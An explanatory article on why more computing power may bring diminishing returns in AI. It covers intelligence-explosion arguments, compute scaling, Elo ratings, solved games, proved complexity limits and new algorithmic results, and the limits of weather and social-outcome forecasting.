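# Diminishing returns in AI progress: why more computing power may not bring proportionally better solutions

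## What diminishing returns to computing power means

Computing power has diminishing returns when each extra unit of it improves the result by less than the unit before. For example, a chess program plays better on a faster processor, and adding the same amount of speed again improves its play by less. Economists describe many inputs this way, from fertilizer to factory machines, and the pattern is common in computing. In artificial intelligence (AI), it raises the question of whether machines with vastly more computing power will also be vastly more capable, or whether most of the extra power will bring only small gains.

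The dispute goes back to an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

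The word "unquestionably" rests on an assumption about returns. Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it will be or how hard the next improvement will be. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, double the money would probably buy ultraintelligence. This was a guess, with no measurements to support it, and it implies a very steep return, since doubling the cost would be enough to go from ordinary human intelligence to intelligence beyond any human's.

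Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputed this point in a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, beginning with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018). ("Singularity" is a later name for the moment when machine intelligence runs away.) If machine intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level, it grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. But the rate may be proportional only to the logarithm of that level, because designing better machines gets harder in the way that playing better chess does. Felten calculated in the second post that intelligence after a time T would then grow roughly like T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He found this second case very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. The post does not establish that designing machines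 resembles chess, and Felten granted that nobody can know for sure.

### Counting computation

Researchers call the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system *compute*, and they usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of a fixed base, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the EU's AI Act. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation on these numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Some chips multiply and add in one step, which Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models, counts as two FLOP.

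FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, but people often mix them up. *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone in an online chat put the human brain at 10¹⁶ "flops" and the training of the language model GPT-3 at 10²³ "flops", and concluded that the training took ten million times more computation than the brain. The brain figure is almost certainly a speed and the training figure a total. A brain running at that speed would perform 10²³ operations in ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

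Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the compute used to train the final version of a system, so figures for it normally leave out failed runs and earlier experiments. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A person doing one sum a second would need roughly a billion times the age of the universe to match it.

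Such totals are affordable because of a long fall in the price of computing, which most people know as Moore's law. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, looked at how many components a chip should hold to make each one cheapest. The number was then about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page, this forecast extended a line through just five data points, and in 1975 Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Chip companies then planned around the forecast, which helped make it come true. The phrase now often covers the speed and capacity of computers in general. Felten uses it in that looser sense, with a doubling every 18 months, which makes 33 doublings over fifty years, or an increase of nearly ten billion times.

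### Three kinds of return

The *marginal return* to compute is the extra output from one more unit of compute. Returns diminish when the marginal return falls as compute grows. Much of the argument about AI is over whether it falls slowly or very fast.

A *power law* is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. It has the form output = a × Cᵞ, where C is compute and a and γ are constants. Output is proportional to compute when γ is 1, and returns diminish when γ is between 0 and 1. Square-root returns are the case γ = ½. With *logarithmic returns*, output = a + b × log₁₀ C, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b. The table compares three systems that all score 1 with one unit of compute. For the logarithmic one, a and b are both 1.

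| Compute | Proportional returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 4 |

In the last column, going from 1 to 10 units of compute takes nine extra units and adds one point. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 extra units and also adds one point, so each extra unit adds, on average, a hundredth as much. Under square-root returns, it adds a tenth as much. Raising the score from 1 to 5 takes a total of 5 units of compute under proportional returns, 25 under square-root returns, and 10,000 under logarithmic returns.

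Economists generally assume power laws when they model how inputs become outputs. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and concluded that returns to compute in these fields are logarithmic, which means compute has to grow exponentially for performance to rise linearly. They also fitted power laws to the same data and got exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies output by only 1.12. Over a few factors of ten, a power law that shallow is hard to tell from a logarithm. The two eventually diverge, because each tenfold increase in compute adds 12% of a growing output under the power law but a fixed amount under the logarithm, though it can take an enormous range of compute for the difference to become noticeable.

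### Progress per unit of compute and progress per year

Returns describe how much a given increase in compute improves results. Progress per year depends both on these returns and on how fast compute is increasing, so diminishing returns don't necessarily stop progress or even slow it from one year to the next.

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that output rises by b with each tenfold increase in compute, and compute multiplies by a factor g every year. After t years compute has grown by a factor of gᵗ, and output has risen by b × log₁₀ gᵗ = b × t × log₁₀ g, which is a straight line in time. If compute grows fivefold a year, for example, log₁₀ 5 is about 0.7, so output rises by about 0.7b every year for as long as that growth lasts. Improvement is steady over time even though each further gain of b takes ten times as much compute as the last.

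Yearly progress looks even better under a power law, because exponential growth in compute then produces exponential, though slower, growth in output. With γ = 0.05 and compute growing fivefold each year, output rises by about 8% a year.

Diminishing returns make progress depend on continued growth in compute. If compute in the logarithmic system rose by one unit a year instead of fivefold, the first extra point would arrive after 9 years, the second after 99 and the third after 999. Conversely, if the growth rate of compute itself goes up, so does progress per year. Felten doubted that such accelerating growth happens much, and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human output has done so over the long run. He noted that world population once grew at about 0.001% a year, then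 at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%.

Current AI appears to combine fast-growing input with steady gains in output. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Other things changed besides compute, so the 20 points per tenfold increase in compute that these figures imply may not all be due to compute. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds a rise of only 6 points a year for models that do not do this, yet it fits a single fivefold trend to training compute for the whole period since 2020.

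The roughly fivefold annual growth in compute comes mostly from spending more money, and a smaller part comes from better chips. The cost of training a leading model grows 3.5 times a year, while chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year, and multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold growth. Epoch AI thinks these trends can continue through 2030. By then, at 3.5 times a year, a leading training run would cost about 150 times what it cost in 2026. Thompson and colleagues worry that, in computing generally, once chips stop getting cheaper, exponential growth in compute will mean exponential growth in cost, and buyers may well decide that the next step is not worth it.

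### The Elo rating

A good deal of the evidence on returns comes from games, and researchers measure the strength of game programs with the Elo rating, a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. Ratings predict results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger player should take 64% of the points. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The world chess federation, FIDE, uses printed tables, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to them. The table in FIDE's current regulations (2023) gives 0.64 for every lead from 99 to 106 points.

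Only differences in Elo rating mean anything. A player rated 1,300 has the same expected score against one rated 1,200 as a player rated 2,800 has against one rated 2,700, and zero has no special meaning. FIDE calls the scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations, though Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill. The scale is also logarithmic, so each 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, and each 100 points multiplies it by about 1.8. A program that gains 100 points with every new generation of hardware adds a constant amount to its rating and multiplies its odds by a constant factor, and people who look at the same record may reasonably disagree about whether that is slow.

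### Where diminishing returns come from

Returns to computing power can diminish for four reasons. Some tasks have a best possible score that no amount of computing power can raise. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two careful players will always draw. In other tasks, chance decides part of the outcome, so some error remains even for a forecaster who makes perfect use of all knowable information. In a third group, improvement is always possible, but each step takes several times as much computing power as the last. A game program that considers ten options at every turn must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six. Finally, some processes include a part that faster computers do not speed up, such as the months a patient in a drug trial has to take the drug. As the rest of the process gets faster, that part takes up a larger share of the total time.

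## Problems that have a best possible answer

In tic-tac-toe, a player who makes no mistakes can't lose, so even an opponent with a billion times more computing power can at best draw. A task's *ceiling* is the best score any player or program could reach, however capable. Extra compute may help a great deal until a program reaches the ceiling, but after that it can only produce the same result sooner.

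Chess, checkers and Go also have ceilings. Suppose two players take turns, nothing is hidden or left to chance, and the game must end. Every finished game has a known result. One move earlier, the player to move has a win if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Otherwise, the position is a draw. Repeating this step back to the start gives every position a definite result under perfect play. This proves that a ceiling exists, but for most popular games the calculation is far too long for anyone to carry out.

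### Solved games

Solving a game means proving how it ends when neither player makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result but no strategy for achieving it. For example, the first player can always win the board game Hex, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the correct result for every position that can arise.

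Allen and Allis independently showed in 1988 that the first player can force a win in Connect Four. The first player wins by starting in the centre column, but the best defence delays the win until the 41st ply (a ply is one move by one player), when the 42-disc board is almost full. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) computed a table of the correct result for every position, which took 47 hours on a single processor core. An earlier team had estimated that such a table would take 93 days on a machine with more memory. Böck's better method saved most of that time, but the result with best play is still the first-player win found in 1988.

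Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on checkers in 1989. They worked backwards from finished games to build a database with the correct result for all 39 trillion positions that have ten or fewer pieces. Other programs searched forwards from the start until the lines of play they needed reached positions in the database. The programs could skip most of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions, because proving that a player can always draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. By the team's rough count, the forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million. The database for eight pieces took seven years to compute the first time, but faster computers let the team repeat the work in a month in 2001.

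Checkers is a draw if both players play perfectly. Grandmasters had believed this for decades before it was proved. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that Othello is also a draw, as expert players had predicted. Othello has around 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa selected about 1.5 billion of them, each with 36 empty squares, whose results together would determine the result from the starting position. Solving them took a search through 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

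The checkers and Othello proofs are weak solutions, which guarantee less than the word "perfect" suggests. Takizawa's software never loses, but it may not take advantage of a blunder, so a poor player could still draw. A program with no guarantee could well win more games against weak opponents.

Chess and full-size Go are still far from solved (*Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, 2025), and Takizawa thinks chess may need theoretical breakthroughs as well as more computing power. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes and also solved other boards of up to 30 points. A full board has 361. They also found that the best possible result depends on fine details of the rules. On a 4 × 7 board, Black can win all 28 points under a simplified rule about repeated positions, but best play gives Black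 a margin of only 12 under the stricter rule, which forbids recreating any earlier position.

### Proofs that no method can do better

A few lines of arithmetic can sometimes establish a limit. Suppose you have five objects of different weights and a balance that shows only which of two objects is heavier. You want to sort all five by weight in as few weighings as possible.

Five objects can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. Each weighing has two possible outcomes, so six weighings can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 different sequences of outcomes. There are more orders than sequences, so at least two orders must produce the same sequence. A person or program will give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them. Any method that always finds the right order therefore needs at least seven weighings.

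Seven weighings are also enough to put the five objects in order. We first weigh A against B and C against D, and then weigh the two heavier objects against each other. Suppose B is heavier than A, D is heavier than C, and D is heavier than B. Then A, B and D are in ascending order, and C is lighter than D. We place E by weighing it against B and then against either A or D, which brings the total to five. Because C is lighter than D, we only need to place it among A, B and possibly E. We weigh C against the middle one and then, if necessary, against one of the others, for a total of at most seven weighings. If the early weighings come out differently, the same method works with the letters swapped.

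The same counting argument works for longer lists. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a textbook method that sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no other comparison method can reduce this worst case by more than about 2.4%. The limit does not apply to methods that learn about the items in other ways. For example, a clerk can sort numbered forms by putting each one in the pigeonhole with its number, without comparing any forms. Every proved limit of this kind holds for a stated set of permitted operations, and a method that uses other operations may do better.

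In most practical problems, the gap between the proved limit and the best method is wider, but the proved limit still limits how much improvement is left. For example, suppose a delivery van has to visit 100 customers and return to the depot. The number of possible routes has more than 150 digits, so a planner can't try them all and usually doesn't know whether a much better route exists than the good one already found. One way to find out is to calculate a length that no route can beat. A round trip uses two roads at every stop, one to arrive and one to leave, so the planner can add up the lengths of the two shortest roads at each stop, then halve the total because every road joins two stops.

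Suppose this lower bound is 940 km and the planner's route is 1,000 km long. Then no computer, however powerful, can save more than 60 km, or 6%. Finding a shorter route or proving a higher bound reduces the possible saving. With a route of 970 km and a bound of 965 km, at most 5 km could still be saved. If the route's length equals the bound, the route is the shortest possible. Without a bound, even after years of searching, the planner would know only that nobody has found a shorter route.

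### The Rating of God

Ed Felten applied the idea of a ceiling to chess in January 2018, in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He imagined a match between a strong player, Alice, and God, who always makes the best move. (If several moves lead to the same result under perfect play, they are all best.) Alice makes a non-optimal move 1% of the time, and each player makes 50 moves in a game. She therefore makes one mistake every two games on average, so at most half of her games contain a mistake. At worst, she loses all of those. In the other half she plays as well as God does, and over many games she gets half the points. This gives her at least 25% of the points overall.

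A score of 25% corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or about 191 Elo points, which Felten rounded to 200. Alice's rating is therefore no more than about 200 points below the highest possible rating, which Felten called the "Rating of God". The true gap could be smaller. If Alice's mistakes fall at random, some games will contain two or more, so about 60% of her games (0.99⁵⁰) will contain none. She then scores at least 30%, and the gap is at most about 145 points.

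The arithmetic is correct if we accept the error rate. But chess is unsolved, so in most positions nobody can be certain which moves are mistakes. An opponent who steers the game into difficult positions may also cause more mistakes than usual, in which case Alice's error rate against ordinary opponents would be too low to use here. Chess has been proved to have a ceiling, but Felten's figure for it, a rating of around 3,600, is an estimate suggested by the work of the chess researcher Ken Regan.

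In early 2018, Felten rated Stockfish, a leading chess program, at around 3,400. AlphaZero, a new program from Google's DeepMind that had learned chess by playing against itself, might have been around 3,500. The best programs had been gaining about 50 points a year. At that rate, AlphaZero would reach Regan's ceiling in two years and Stockfish in four. Felten forecast that progress would "flatline within a few years".

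This forecast is hard to check against ratings because Elo ratings compare players within a connected group, and the ratings of programs that mostly play each other can drift away from the scale Regan used. The forecast date is also sensitive to the estimated ceiling. If the ceiling were 3,800, AlphaZero's successors could have kept gaining 50 points a year for six years instead of two.

Draws give a more direct test. Suppose chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe. Any real mistake against a perfect opponent then loses the game, so a player's score is half of its share of flawless games. Felten calculated that AlphaZero would score about 36% against a perfect opponent, which means it would play flawlessly in 72% of its games. If two such players met and their mistakes were independent, both would be flawless in about 52% of their games, and those games would be draws.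 If each was flawless 95% of the time, at least 90% of their games would be draws. Draws should therefore become more common as programs approach perfect play. The best engines do draw very often from the normal starting position, and organisers of computer championships use lopsided openings to get more decisive games. This fits Felten's forecast but does not confirm it, because two programs with the same blind spots will also draw with each other if neither notices the other's mistakes.

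In the comments on Felten's post, a reader who plays correspondence chess at master level suggested a better test. Researchers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so someone could have an engine play these positions without access to the answers and count its mistakes. This would measure real errors, though only in endgames. The same reader thought that AlphaZero's results and new style of play refuted the belief that earlier engines were close to perfect. Another reader complained that DeepMind had weakened Stockfish for its match with AlphaZero by switching off its opening and endgame tables, and estimated AlphaZero's rating at only 2,780. Felten doubted that the rating was anywhere near that low but agreed that judging AlphaZero fully would take more experiments.

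### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

A limit in chess matters little to someone who expects machines to surpass people at everything. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considered whether general intelligence has a limit as well. He used a definition of intelligence from earlier work with a colleague: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, an agent's score is its average expected performance across all possible environments, on a scale from zero to one, with more weight on simpler environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. Hutter wrote that, at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

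AIXI is a mathematical definition that no computer can run, so real machines can approach its score but never reach it. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but Hutter considered this infeasible in practice. There might be enough matter in the universe to build a machine that could do it for chess, but there probably isn't enough for Go.

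The existence of a maximum score doesn't settle how much smarter a machine could get in ways that matter. Hutter showed that if a score I can approach 1, rescaling it to 1/(1 − I) removes the upper limit. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. He found the original scale more plausible for chess, where an extra 0.001 seems a tiny improvement. But in a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race. He called the comparison with sport "an admittedly weak analogy". He added that the real world is far richer than chess, and possibly without limit, so a more suitable measure of intelligence might have no maximum.

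If intelligence has a maximum, how much an AI could gain depends on how close humans already are to it. Agents at the maximum can differ only in speed and available information. If humans were already close, a machine with enormous computing power would be faster than us and somewhat better at reaching its goals, and we could follow what it did by watching a recording in slow motion. Hutter thought it unlikely that humans are this close but could not rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he saw no good argument that this progression should end near us.

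In checkers, the best human player was close to the ceiling. Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, and in 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the program the Alberta team had built to challenge the world champion. In chess, the ceiling is much higher than any human has reached. A player rated 2,800 is among the best in the world, but if perfect play is worth 3,600, they would score only about 1% against it. Proving that a task has a ceiling therefore isn't enough to show how far machines can surpass people at it.

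Machines can also become more numerous after they stop getting better. Michael Morehouse, another reader of Felten's post, asked why unlimited copying of a near-perfect program should not count as an explosion. Felten answered that more copies of a near-perfect chess player would change human life very little. Morehouse replied that near-perfect stock-pickers or managers would make a large difference. This may well be true, but it needs evidence from outside games because, as a third commenter noted, chess and Go have fixed rules, complete information and an obvious way to tell who won, and running a company has none of these.

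### Limits that were only conjectures

Felten's argument and the sorting bound both concern provable limits. Computer scientists have also relied on many unproven limits, often believing that no faster method existed because decades of searching had failed to find one. In October and November 2026, AI systems showed that several of these beliefs were wrong.

For some of the problems, the supposed limit was n log n steps, where n is the size of the input. For a million items, n log n is about 20 million, using logarithms to base 2. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) proved that two n-digit binary numbers can be multiplied in a number of steps proportional to n log n. It did not prove that this many steps are necessary, though most experts believed they were.

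On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers that needs fewer steps than n log n as n grows. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) explains that its running time is proportional to n × (log n)^(1 − ε), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸² in the first version. For numbers with a million binary digits, this lowers the formula's value by less than one part in 10⁵⁴. Harvey nevertheless considered the improvement enormous. Theorists care about how the saving grows as the numbers get longer without limit, and by that standard it is far larger than the gains from the previous record-breaking algorithms. Many of the other results OpenAI released that day confirmed what mathematicians already suspected, but Harvey remarked that this one was not even supposed to be true.

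The same release broke the n log n barrier for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its component frequencies. That barrier had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for the new algorithms but expected some of the ideas behind the release to have practical value once people understood them. Larger savings followed within weeks. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, refined other researchers' method, which reduces the exponent of log n from 1 to about 0.997. For a million samples, this would save less than 1% even if everything else stayed equal.

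On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of log n is ½. The result applies to *linear circuits*, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. A linear circuit starts with the samples of the signal. At each step, it takes two values it already has, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. The proof shows that n × (log n)^(½ + ε) steps are enough for any ε above zero, however small. It also shows that every linear circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times n × √(log n) steps. These bounds nearly match, so the result replaces an assumed limit with a proved one.

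Earlier proofs of an n log n limit covered only restricted methods. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, applies only to circuits in which no constant is larger than one in absolute value. The new proof allows any constants, including very large ones that would cause rounding errors on a real computer. It also leaves out the time spent moving data, which is often most of the running time in practice. Even without these practical problems, the possible speedup is modest. Maier calculates that, ignoring constant factors, a perfect implementation would handle a million samples at most four to five times faster, because √(log n) is then about 4.5.

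AI has also shown that the best possible solution to one problem is slower than researchers had expected. Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) with the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had conjectured that the exponent could come down almost to 2. It can't go below 2, because any method has to read all n² entries. On the same day as the Fourier result, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For very large matrices, doubling the width therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, instead of the factor close to 4 that the conjecture would have allowed. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the value of the exponent as one of the central open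 questions of its field for more than fifty years.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each condition involving up to three of them, and the task is to find values that meet every condition. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work, and ten times the compute handles only about 3.3 more variables. Under the hypothesis, better methods can slow this growth, but the work still grows exponentially with n. If the hypothesis is true, the returns to compute, measured by the size of problem solved, will always be logarithmic.

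OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model discovered. 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. As problems get larger, each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds more and more variables to the problems that can be solved, so returns are better than logarithmic.

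Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, by proving that if it is true, each of them needs at least a certain number of steps. Those proofs are valid, but the hypothesis is false, so they no longer establish any limit. That doesn't make the problems easy. As Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation also does not establish that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

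The new algorithms do not yet help anyone solve a 3-SAT problem faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method just tries every combination unless a problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits into a computer's memory, it still doubles its work with each extra variable.

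## Problems limited by chance

A perfect checkers player never loses, but a perfect weather forecaster would still sometimes be wrong. This unavoidable error is called *irreducible error*.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster knows this exactly. The forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 when the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 when it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who knows nothing about the event and says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so knowing the exact odds lowers the expected score by only 16%.

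For a true probability p and a forecast q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the lowest possible expected error, and the second comes from misjudging the odds. For an event with a 70% chance, the lowest possible expected error is 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.22, so correcting it to 70% improves the score by less than 5%. The minimum is only 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, so a forecaster can get a better score just by answering easier questions.

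### Randomness, chaos and missing information

A radioactive atom may or may not decay in the next hour, and according to standard quantum mechanics nothing about the atom determines which. Neither data nor reasoning can improve on the known odds. The weather follows physical laws that are, for practical purposes, deterministic, but it is also chaotic, so tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones later. Better measurements help, though they get expensive. With a shuffled deck of cards, the order is already fixed and the only problem is missing information. Turning over the top card provides that information, but studying its back for longer does not.

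More computing power mainly reduces errors that come from using the available information poorly. A faster computer can run a more detailed weather model or process more news before an election, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody took. The lowest achievable error for the same event can therefore differ between forecasters with different information, so anyone who calls an error irreducible needs to say what information they assume.

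### Perfect play in poker

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two cards that the other can't see. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a nearly perfect strategy by having a program play against itself on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. For every decision, the program added up how much more it would have won with each alternative, then chose the alternatives with the largest totals more often. Repeating this many times produced a strategy that hardly any opponent could beat on average.

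Even an opponent who knew the whole strategy could win no more per hand than about a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Bowling and colleagues called the game essentially solved because a lifetime of play would not reliably reveal such a small flaw. Someone who exploited it perfectly for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, would still have slightly less than a 95% chance of finishing ahead.

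The program still loses many hands to much weaker players. Luck typically moves a player's winnings up or down by about five big blinds per hand. If the program wins 0.05 big blinds per hand on average against some opponent, its expected lead after 100 hands is 5 big blinds. Luck will typically add or subtract about 50, so the program will be ahead after only about 54% of such sessions. After 10,000 hands, the expected lead and the typical swing are both 500, and the chance of being ahead is 84%. After 100,000 hands, the chance is over 99.9%, because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the swing grows only with the square root. Against another perfect player, if the two take turns as dealer, the average result is zero, and more compute cannot raise it.

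### Chaos and the weather

In a simple chaotic system, small errors grow by a constant factor in each period of time. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches 32 units. If we measure today's weather with an error of 1 unit, the error is 2 units after two days, 4 after four and 32 after ten. If we start with half a unit instead, the forecast is useful for two more days, because the error takes that long to reach 1 unit. Each further halving adds another two days. Ten extra days need five halvings, or 2⁵ = 32 times the precision, and twenty extra days need about 1,000 times.

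The returns to precision are logarithmic, and greater precision may also require many more measurements. If measurement errors are random and independent, averaging a hundred readings is only ten times as precise as taking one, so 32 times the precision takes about 1,000 times as many readings.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. A small error in a single thundercloud grows quickly, then affects the surrounding storm and eventually the weather of a whole region. Each halving of the measurement error therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, no number of halvings would add more than four days. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it would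 limit forecasts however good the measurements were.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, show this pattern in two physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations for the motion and heat of the air. The smallest initial errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so reducing them further helped less and less.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that day-to-day weather could be usefully forecast about 10 days ahead. They calculated that reducing the initial error to a tenth would extend this by as much as 5 days. If the error had doubled every two days at a constant rate, the same reduction would have added 6.6 days. Their estimate fits the traditional view that the limit is around two weeks.

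In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They took forecasts for 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecasts closer to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But finding the right starting conditions requires data on the later weather, so the method can't be used for real forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. Much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in the measurements.

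AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no butterfly effect in any of the standard AI weather models they tested, although these models forecast very well. They traced both findings to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. A model trained on such data learns the average effect of these processes on the weather but doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of errors within them. In a simplified artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, models trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, forecast about seven times more accurately than models trained on the full data. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves forward one hour at a time.

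The success of these models also disproved an older belief about how much data forecasting needs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but current models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day very similar to today, whereas neural networks can learn general patterns without such a close match.

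### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists have a less precise theory of how errors grow in their field, but they can test how well anyone can predict outcomes from the available data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported a large test of this kind in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The test's organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between each child's birth and the age of nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. These were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, its level of material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

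Participants built their models using the outcomes for half the families. The organisers kept other families' outcomes secret for the final test, which 160 teams entered. They scored entries by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average outcome. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These entries were only slightly better than a simple four-variable statistical model, which used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the time of the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine.

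The size of the teams' errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction method. We would expect this if the data contained little more useful information, but it doesn't prove that life would be this unpredictable with better data. The data also had three times as many variables as families, so even useful patterns may have been hard to learn.

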